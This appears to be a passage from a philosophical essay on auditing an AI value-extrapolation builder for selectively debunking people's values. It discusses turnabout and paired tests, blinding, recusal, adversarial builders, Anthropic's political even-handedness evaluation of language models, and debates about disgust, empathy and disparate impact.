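The psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested a simpler version of this comparison in 1994 because he worried that researchers who study politics were letting their own politics affect their standards of evidence. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), credit him with the "turnabout" thought experiment. Before judging a politically charged paper, reviewers ask themselves and their colleagues how they would react if someone used the same standards of evidence to argue for the mirror-image conclusion.

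The climate scientist Curry (2014) reproduces long passages from Tetlock's original paper in *Is the road to scientific hell paved with good moral intentions*. In them, Tetlock, who also co-wrote the 2015 article, says that the field needs procedures that hold popular and unpopular hypotheses to the same standards, and that telling everyone to be fair-minded isn't enough. He thought complete neutrality about values was impossible but still useful as a benchmark.

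Duarte and colleagues give an example of a turnabout. A study of the "denial of environmental realities" asked people whether humans will eventually learn enough about nature to control it, and counted agreement as a sign of denial. Duarte and colleagues reply that the statement is a prediction, so there is not yet a fact to deny. They add that accusing people who disagree with it of being in denial about human creativity would be no more justified.

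A builder can try the same thing on the notes about Ruth. If the builder wrote that she "absorbed" her duties from her mother, they can try writing that Omar "absorbed" his concern for strangers from his church. A builder who would rather write that Omar "learned" it has already started to debunk Ruth's value by choosing "absorbed" for her.

Turnabouts are quick and easy, but they rely on people to predict their own reactions. A reviewer may sincerely imagine being just as strict with the mirror-image paper, then accept it with less scrutiny when it arrives. The bias blind spot gives some reason to expect this. A paired test doesn't need such predictions, because the builder has to judge both values.

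### Paired prompts for language models

Something close to a paired test already exists for chatbots. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test gives a model two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones, and compares the answers.

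The test has 1,350 pairs covering nine types of task and 150 topics. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the tasks represent common ways people might ask Claude for help. They include writing a persuasive essay, evaluating the evidence for a claim and telling a funny story.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, compares their depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The other two measures are how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses to help.

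On even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four as about equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Meta's Llama 4 scored 66% and had the highest refusal rate, at 9%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic first published the Sonnet 4.5 figure as 28% and corrected it eleven days later.

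Anthropic used one of its own models, Sonnet 4.5, to grade its models, so it repeated part of the grading with other models as a check. On whether a pair was even-handed, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This shows that the models grade consistently, but they could still share a bias.

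The grader models sometimes applied different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a check on 250 prompts, the graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A builder's raters could make a similar mistake if they judged two histories by their tone rather than by what happened in them.

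The companies' models weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models with standing instructions to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without them, and it acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the scores. It also says that the test mostly covers American politics, assesses only one answer to one short prompt, and weights every topic equally.

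Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that a month earlier, OpenAI said its own testing had found GPT-5 less politically biased than any of its previous models. This is compatible with GPT-5's lower score on Anthropic's test, because the two companies compared it with different models. A model could also help both sides equally well and still lean one way when someone asks for its own opinion.

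A builder who adapts this method can avoid the problem of grading, because the only verdicts are to keep a value or discard it. The builder should also report which side got the worse answer in any failures, which Anthropic's main scores leave out. If a score of 94% means that about 80 of the 1,350 pairs failed, it matters whether each side got the worse answer in 40 of them or one side got it in 75.

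None of this shows whether these models debunk values evenly. In the test, they write essays and weigh evidence about policies but never decide whether someone's childhood discredits their beliefs, so a model could pass and still treat Nadia more harshly than Petra.

### Deleting names and advising enemies

An auditor can also examine the builder's rules before anyone applies them. Yudkowsky offers two thought experiments that help with this.

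In the first, a man called Dennis thinks it would be fair for him to own the world, and objects to coherent extrapolated volition because it doesn't give him the world. Yudkowsky asks what anyone else would want him to do about Dennis. Other people might also like to own the world, but Yudkowsky says he will delete their names from any advice before he reads it, so they can recommend only a general policy. Even a completely selfish adviser would do best to recommend ignoring people like Dennis, since otherwise Dennis might get the world.

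To apply this test to debunking criteria, the auditor should delete the names of values as well as people. "A childhood origin discredits a value, unless the value is concern for strangers" then stops at "unless the value is", and the builder has to explain the exemption in general terms. But a builder can favour someone without naming them. "A year of reading moral philosophy makes up for a childhood origin" contains no names, yet it suits Omar much better than Ruth.

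Yudkowsky's other thought experiment deals better with rules like that. People had asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built a powerful AI. He imagines programmers who keep all of al-Qaeda's moral views but are clever, cautious and afraid of ruining the future through their own mistake. One suggests working out what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building the same machine, and then following it themselves. Another says they should tell him to study the Qur'an. A third replies that the American would never take that advice, and that they need something general enough to save a person from errors he doesn't know he is making.

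Yudkowsky applies the same test to himself and follows the advice he would give the terrorists. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his volition rather than trust his present self. They would also ask him to include the whole world's wishes, because they couldn't persuade him to include only those of Muslims.

A builder who likes the rule about reading moral philosophy can imagine an equally careful builder who agrees with Ruth and proposes that twenty years of faithful practice makes up for a value's childhood origin. If the first builder wouldn't want the second to use that rule alone, they shouldn't use their own alone either. Both might accept a broader rule, for example that a childhood origin no longer counts against a value once its holder has had a serious opportunity to change their mind. Reading or years of teasing from friends could provide that opportunity.

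The result depends on how the builder imagines the opponent. The terrorists Yudkowsky imagines have studied evolutionary psychology and decision theory, so they already share many of his ideas about good reasoning. A real opponent might not share them, and might give advice he would find useless.

People may also accept a general rule only because they expect it to favour their own values. Yudkowsky says the terrorists would want the extrapolation to go far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam. He wouldn't want them to find out that the extrapolation would make everyone an atheist, because they might then interfere. Two builders should therefore agree on their rules before either knows which values the rules will remove, and they need some way to hold each other to the agreement afterwards.

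### Turning the criteria on the builder

Ballantyne writes that a charge of bias that also fits the accuser "will explode in our hands". Before judging anyone else, a builder can check for this problem by listing ten of their own values and asking a colleague to trace and score the origin of each. A colleague should do this because people tend to miss their own biases, an effect known as the bias blind spot.

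Suppose six of the ten meet the childhood criterion, and the builder isn't inclined to give up any of them. Either the builder thinks the criterion is too broad or has an unwritten exemption in mind. In both cases, Ruth should benefit from the discovery too.

This check can detect criteria that the builder would apply only to other people, but not a criterion that happens to spare the builder. For example, a builder with atheist parents loses nothing by adopting "learned from a religious authority" as a criterion, so they would also have to ask whether it covers every kind of authority a child might trust.

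### Hiding the value while scoring its origin

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which a computer alters the data so that they don't know what they have found until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). This keeps them from choosing a method because it gives the answer they want. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue in *Nature* that other scientists should use blind analysis more often.

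Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding takes at least two parties, one to disguise the data and another to plan the analysis. A builder could have one person interview Ruth, another mask the value in the transcript, and a third score the value's origin. "Mum took me to the cemetery twice a year" might become "Mum took me somewhere connected with this value twice a year".

The disguise may not work, so the scorers should also guess the value in each history from two possibilities. The disguise is working if they are right about half the time, but not if they are right for 80 histories out of 100.

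Blinding prevents some bias, and it can also help detect bias if a second group of scorers sees the same histories with the values left in. If seeing the values worsens the scores for Ruth's values but not for Omar's, the scorers have been reacting to what the values are about. Simoiu and colleagues mention a similar approach to studying the police, in which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway use stops made at night, when officers can't easily see a driver's race.

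*Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society* (MacCoun, 2020) examines the promise and limits of blinding. One limit for a builder is that the interviewer knows what the value is, and may have questioned Ruth more sharply than Omar before anyone disguised the transcripts. Another is that scorers sometimes need to know the value. For example, they can't tell whether a man's distrust of newcomers depends on a false rumour if they don't know whom he distrusts.

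### Deciding in advance

Before meeting any subjects, a builder can publish the criteria, the age at which childhood ends, the number of interviews, the grounds for exemption and the number of runs. An auditor can then compare this plan with the records. This would reveal a changed age limit, an extra interview with one of Ruth's cousins, or an unannounced second run. Fixing the number of runs also limits how many bits of influence a builder can gain from reruns.

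No plan covers every case. Suppose an aunt brought Ruth up for two years, and the plan mentions only parents. The builder has to decide whether the aunt counts, and may already know which answer would remove Ruth's value. Blinding, which hides the outcome from the analyst until the method is final, helps with this. If the person who decides about the aunt doesn't know which value is at stake, they can adapt the plan without favouring anyone.

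The plan should also say what happens if the builder is appalled by the result. Yudkowsky discusses whether programmers should look at the outcome before they let their AI act on it. He points out that the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists, though glad that slavery had ended, would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. He expects even a good future to contain something that would horrify us, so the builder's horror is weak evidence that the procedure has gone wrong.

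He doesn't want to trust the procedure blindly either. He considers a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would answer only yes or no. Such a judge can stop a disaster but can't ask for Omar's value to be restored. If the builder changes the procedure after a "no" and tries again, that counts as another run.

### Stepping aside

Ballantyne suggests borrowing recusal from universities, where deans, heads of department and journal editors sometimes leave a decision to someone else because they might be biased. He doubts that people can always tell when they should recuse themselves, and hopes for methods that would exclude them at the right times, though he isn't sure how these would work.

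The builder's ratings from the paired test could provide such a method. If the builder has rated every value from 1 (strongly reject) to 7 (strongly agree), the rule might be that someone else judges any value rated 1, 2, 6 or 7. The high ratings are important to include because a builder can be unfair to Ruth by being too kind to Omar.

Recusal can reveal bias only if the replacement's verdicts can be compared with the builder's. The builder could write down a provisional verdict on each value before handing it over, and an auditor could later check whether the replacement judged the values the builder rejects more favourably. But if the replacement shares the builder's views, they may agree on every verdict. Replacements with different views can be hard to find. Duarte and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of social psychologists in which 85% called themselves liberal and 6% conservative.

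### Builders who disagree

Duarte and colleagues also recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposed views work on the same question together. Two opposed builders could instead work separately, with the same subjects and the same published criteria, and compare their results:

| | Removed from Ruth's 50 values | Removed from Omar's 50 values |
|---|---|---|
| Builder who agrees with Omar | 18 | 6 |
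| Builder who agrees with Ruth | 12 | 11 |

The first builder removes six more of Ruth's values than the second does, and the second removes five more of Omar's. Each person's history is the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the builders. Simoiu and colleagues describe similar reasoning in a study of the police by Kate Antonovics and Brian Knight. Antonovics and Knight treat it as evidence of discrimination if officers search drivers of another race more often than drivers of their own.

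The table shows which values the two builders disagree on, but not which builder is at fault, and both may be. For each of those values, they can compare how many relatives they interviewed, what they asked, and which exemptions they accepted.

This method can't detect a bias that both builders share. Simoiu and colleagues make the same criticism of another test, by Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang, which misses discrimination when officers of different races are similarly biased. If both builders think that serious reflection happens only in books and seminars, neither will ask what Ruth thinks about in the car. The builders should therefore differ in education and way of life as well as in their moral views.

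In reply to a proposal for more political diversity in social psychology, Ditto and colleagues (2015) argue in *Political Bias is Tenacious* that adding non-liberals would probably not help researchers agree on the truth any faster, though it might broaden the questions they ask and the data they collect. Broader questions would still be useful to a builder, because someone who agrees with Ruth is more likely to ask what Omar learned in church.

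## What can pass the tests and still favour the builder?

The tests compare verdicts on values whose origins match. They do not check the criteria, the wording that describes each origin, the choice of values to test, or the people who decide whether two histories match. A builder who agrees with Omar could choose any of these to favour Omar's values and then apply the criteria consistently. Ruth would still lose her values, but some of these choices would not count as selective debunking, because values with the same profile would get the same verdict.

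### A criterion chosen for what it removes

Suppose the builder finds "strong emotion drives it" too broad and wants to name a particular emotion. Ruth believes that nobody should disturb a grave, and she feels sick at the thought of someone digging up her mother's. Omar sees a photograph of a starving child and feels the child's distress as if it were his own. A rule against disgust threatens Ruth's belief, and one against empathy threatens Omar's. Scholars have made a case against each emotion.

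Disgust also has a well-known defender in the bioethicist Kass (1998), whose *The Wisdom of Repugnance* argued for a ban on human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. He noticed that people called the prospect "revolting" or "grotesque" but often couldn't say why, and he did not hold this against them. He calls repugnance "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" (quoted in Econlib 2009) and asks whether anyone can fully justify their horror at incest, at mutilating a corpse, or even at rape and murder. On this view, Ruth's sick feeling is a sign that she is right about graves.

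Kelly argued the opposite in his book *Yuck!* (2011), and he counts the philosopher Martha Nussbaum as a fellow sceptic. He objects that disgust raises false alarms, makes people judge more harshly and makes it easier to see others as less than human. Its triggers also vary widely between cultures. He accepts that disgust can be a useful motive, but thinks it does more harm than good.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes similar complaints about empathy, by which he means feeling another person's pain. In the Guernica interview *The Trouble with Empathy*, he calls it narrow, biased and insensitive to numbers. He says it makes people care more about one little girl stuck in a well than about climate change, and more about someone from their own group than about a stranger.

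The two rules would remove different values:

| Value | Rule against disgust | Rule against empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: nobody should disturb a grave | Discard | Keep |
| A neighbour: nobody should clone human beings | Discard | Keep |
| Ruth: she owes more to her brother, whose troubles she feels as her own | Keep | Discard |
| Omar: a stranger's suffering matters as much as his brother's | Keep | Discard |

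A builder who agrees with Omar can adopt the first rule and cite Kelly, while one who agrees with Ruth about graves can adopt the second and cite Bloom. Either builder could then run 200 matched pairs without a disagreement, because both members of each pair score the same on the chosen emotion.

A natural reply is that empathy is more reliable than disgust. Empathy responds to suffering, which Ruth and Omar both think matters. It mainly errs in proportion, and a builder can correct that by asking how many people are suffering and how badly. Disgust often responds to things that only resemble a source of infection. This is a good reason to treat the two emotions differently, and it doesn't depend on who is right about graves.

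It is harder to show that disgust makes more moral mistakes overall, because Kass would count revulsion at cloning as a success and Kelly wouldn't. Kelly says neither side can settle such a dispute by appealing to its own well-tuned reactions. He imagines someone who feels disgust at every wrong act and no others. Even her judgements, he says, would be justified by the standard that shows her disgust to be well tuned, not by the disgust. The same would be true of someone with perfectly tuned empathy.

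Kelly also admits that he has no general test for when a psychological mechanism is "problematic", and expects to judge each one separately. This is reasonable, but it lets the builder choose which mechanisms to investigate. Someone who spends ten years studying the faults of disgust and never looks at empathy will have good evidence only against disgust.

### How much does disgust affect moral judgement?

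The builder also needs evidence that disgust produces the values the rule would remove, because people may feel disgusted by an act when they already think it wrong. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish this possibility from the claim that disgust makes people's judgements harsher. They tested that claim by pooling 50 experiments on incidental disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell.

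The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. It was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, and correcting for overestimates removed the effect in the published studies. Even the small average effect may be too high, because one popular film clip shows a drug addict searching a filthy toilet, and viewers may disapprove of him as well as feel sick.

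Tastes and smells seemed to influence moral judgments more than pictures did. But one of the largest effects came from an experiment with only 57 people, some of whom had a bitter drink before judging. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment at several laboratories. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Some of the results went in the opposite direction to the original effect, and none was clearly different from zero.

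A newer analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), pooled 101 studies and found a larger effect, 0.40. The effect falls to 0.30 without the studies of how easily people feel disgust in general. However, the analysis included only peer-reviewed work, where Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects, and the results varied widely between studies.

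The two analyses also differ on which values a rule against disgust would remove. Salvo and colleagues report an effect (0.43) on judgements about breaking moral rules but none on judgements about helping others, although only five studies covered helping. If they are right, the rule would mostly spare values like Omar's. Landy and Goodwin found no difference in the effect between offences against purity, such as sexual taboos, and other offences.

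*Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly (a correlation of 0.23). The link was stronger in some areas of morality than in others. But *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* reports that people found violations of autonomy, such as harming someone, more disgusting than violations of purity. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* found that sensitivity to many other emotions also predicts people's moral judgements, so a builder who cites only disgust research has singled out one emotion among many.

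Most of the experiments concern disgust at something irrelevant, so they don't show how much Ruth's belief depends on her disgust at the thought of an open grave. To use the rule against her, the builder would have to show that she would probably give up the belief if the feeling went away. A strong feeling is not enough to show this about either Ruth or Omar.

### Who decides that a factor is irrelevant?

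People can call a mental shortcut unreliable when they know the right answers, as they do in probability puzzles. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that ethics has no agreed set of right answers, and uses this against Greene and Singer's case for distrusting the footbridge intuition.

Their best argument, as Berker reconstructs it, is that the intuition responds to whether an act is "personal", meaning roughly that the killer harms the victim at close quarters. Since it makes no moral difference whether an act is personal, the argument goes, people should not trust the intuition.

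Brain scans might help with the first premise, but the second is a moral judgement. Greene and Singer accept this. Berker adds that their opponents can argue in parallel that utilitarian intuitions overlook something relevant, such as the fact that a benefit to one person does not make up for a loss to another. The two sides then return to their original moral disagreement. Berker thinks the neuroscience contributes nothing at this point, since the argument would be just as plausible if emotion had no part in it. Greene disagrees, and lists both his notes on Berker's paper and a 2014 article on why neuroscience matters for ethics.

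A builder who declares it irrelevant whether someone is Ruth's brother makes the same kind of judgement. Ruth's feelings respond to that fact, and she could call the builder's feelings defective because they don't. A paired test won't reveal the problem if the builder dismisses everyone's loyalty to their brothers.

Experiments can't settle whether brothers matter, but they can still help when both sides agree that a factor is irrelevant. Ruth and the builder would both want to know if a smell in the interview room had changed her answers, and neither could find out by thinking about it.

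### Concern for kin or concern for others?

Berker also accuses Greene of "a sort of shell game" with descriptions. Greene and his colleagues classed an act as personal if it starts a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. But when Greene asks whether this matters morally, he describes such acts more loosely as "up close and personal". Killing at close quarters seems obviously no worse than killing from a distance, but it is much less obvious that starting a new threat to someone is morally irrelevant.

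The definition didn't even match people's intuitions. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a trolley is heading for five people on a giant revolving tray. Someone can push the tray to swing the five out of danger, but the tray will hit and kill a bystander. Pushing it fits the definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since conceded that the definition fails.

The builder faces a similar choice in describing what evolution gave people. Suppose our ancestors helped the people around them, who were mostly relatives, and this helped their families survive. The builder could call the resulting tendency "concern for kin". Omar's strangers are not his kin, so the evolution criterion would not cover his value. The builder could also call it "concern for others", which ancestors mostly showed to kin because kin were nearby. Omar's value would then be an example of it. Both descriptions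 fit the same history, but Omar would keep his value under only one of them.

The values themselves also have broader and narrower descriptions:

| | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | "Looking after one's family" (evolution explains it) | "Tending a grave that nobody else would miss" (evolution doesn't obviously explain it) |
| Omar | "Caring about other people" (evolution explains it) | "Counting everyone's suffering equally" (evolution doesn't obviously explain it) |

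Ruth's and Omar's values both meet the criterion for debunking if the builder describes both broadly, and neither does if the builder describes both narrowly. The builder can spare only Omar's value by describing Ruth's broadly and his narrowly. A clerk who sees only the resulting scores won't notice that the two values were described differently.

Bloom's argument also lets the builder choose between two words for the same response. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* explains that he rejects empathy but recommends compassion, "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". The builder can therefore count Omar's response to the photograph against him by calling it empathy, or protect it by calling it compassion. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, a review of Bloom's book, says that his ideal is effective altruism, a movement that urges donors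 to help the world's poorest people, much as Omar does. The distinction may be a good one, but a builder who applies it to Omar must also ask whether Ruth acts from fresh grief or from a calmer devotion to her mother.

Philosophers who judge beliefs by the reliability of the process behind them call this the generality problem. The same glance can be described as "seeing", which is a fairly reliable process, or as "seeing at dusk without one's glasses", which is not.

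The builder can narrow the choice of description by finding out what changes the person's response. If Ruth would make the same journey for a friend who asked her to, "looking after one's family" is too narrow a description of her motive, though it seemed broad. If Omar gives as much after reading a table of famine deaths as after seeing a photograph, his value probably doesn't depend on feeling a particular child's pain. People's answers to such questions are not always accurate, and they are weak evidence of what evolution selected. The builder should therefore also work out the verdict under each reasonable description and report which values survive under only one.

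### Values with no matched opposite

Nadia's view of promises to the dead was easy to pair with Petra's, because a grandfather can teach either one. Many values have no such partner. A man's parents may have taught him that a mountain is sacred, but most people who disagree simply don't have the feeling. They never learned not to have it, so there is no history to compare with his. The tester could invent a grandfather who taught that the mountain is only rock, but the builder might treat that story differently just because it is unusual. Love of one's own children is even harder to pair, since evolution did not give people a matching tendency to be indifferent to them.

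Suppose the tester draws 500 values at random and can find partners for 200. The builder gives matching verdicts in all 200 pairs. Of the other 300 values, the builder favours half and disfavours half, and the two halves have the same range of origins. The builder discards 45 of the 150 favoured values and 90 of the 150 disfavoured ones. The test gives a perfect result even though the builder discards disfavoured values twice as often as favoured ones among the 300 that the test doesn't cover.

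The tester should at least report how many values had no partner, and what kinds they were. A value with no opposite can also be paired with a value on another subject, as Ruth's duties to the dead were with her belief about animals. This lets the test cover more values but weakens it, because the verdicts might differ because of the change of subject and not the builder's preferences.

### Judges who share the builder's values

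The raters who check whether two histories match don't know the builder's views, but they may share them. If they think it obvious that promises to the dead lapse, they may assume Petra worked this out for herself, even though in her history her grandfather taught it to her. They will then score her higher than Nadia for reflection.

Because the scores differ, this pair will drop out of the test. Like-minded raters are therefore most likely to remove the pairs that are most likely to expose the builder. The remaining pairs may concern subjects that neither the builder nor the raters feel strongly about.

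Agreement between the raters doesn't solve this, because people with the same bias can agree perfectly. Suppose a tester picks five raters at random from a profession that is 85% liberal and 6% conservative, as in the survey of social psychologists that Duarte and colleagues cite. The chance that all five are liberal is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, and the chance that at least one is conservative is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%.

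The tester could instead recruit two panels with opposed views, have each score every pair, and publish the pairs that either panel wanted to drop. If one panel drops mostly pairs about religion and the other mostly pairs about sexual freedom, their reasons deserve a closer look. But opposed panels can still share an assumption, for example that people reflect only when they put their thoughts into words.

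### Fair in form

Ruth might make two complaints, which American employment law calls disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when that rule excludes many more people from one group and lacks adequate justification.

The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had kept Black workers in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. When the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new workers to have a high-school diploma and pass two general tests for any job outside that department. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Court held that the law also covers practices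 that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer meant no harm.

A paired test looks for something like disparate treatment. A rule against disgust, applied to everyone, might instead have a disparate impact on people who care about purity. (If the builder chose it in order to remove their values, a court would call the equivalent in employment disparate treatment, but intentions are hard to prove.)

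The comparison fails when the builder tries to justify the rule. An employer can defend a test by showing that it measures people's ability to do the job. Duke Power could not show this for its diploma requirement, and white workers hired before the requirement were doing their jobs well without diplomas. But a builder cannot show that people without disgust end up with better values unless everyone already agrees which values are better.

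The law also lists the characteristics it protects, but there is no such list for values. Every useful criterion will remove some kinds of value more often than others, so a builder who had to abandon any criterion with an uneven effect would have no useful ones left.

One part of the legal approach still works without an agreed outcome. A worker can also win by showing that another test would serve the employer's purpose with less effect on the excluded group. Ruth could ask what the rule against disgust is for. If the builder says it is meant to catch irrational fears of contamination, she can propose a criterion that covers only those fears. It would remove a man's belief that touching a foreigner will pollute him, but might spare her belief about graves. A builder who refuses the narrower criterion must explain what else the broad one is meant to catch.

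### An even rule can be a bad one

Suppose a builder discards every value that a person first learned on a weekday, although the day of the week has nothing to do with whether a value deserves trust. The builder keeps excellent records, asks everyone the same questions and makes no exemptions. It treats Ruth and Omar exactly alike and passes every paired test. If people learn values equally often on every day of the week, this rule removes about 71% of everyone's values.

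A second builder uses a good criterion selectively. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 values rest on a distortion, and the builder likes 50 of these and dislikes the other 50. The builder discards 45 of the disliked ones but only 25 of the liked ones, and keeps all the sound values. That makes 30 mistakes, 25 of which protect values the builder likes. The weekday rule makes about 672 mistakes, because it leaves about 29 distorted values in place and removes about 643 sound ones.

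An auditor who checks only for evenness would pass the first builder and fail the second. Counting each builder's mistakes would reverse that judgement, but the auditor can't count them because nobody can say which 100 values are distorted.
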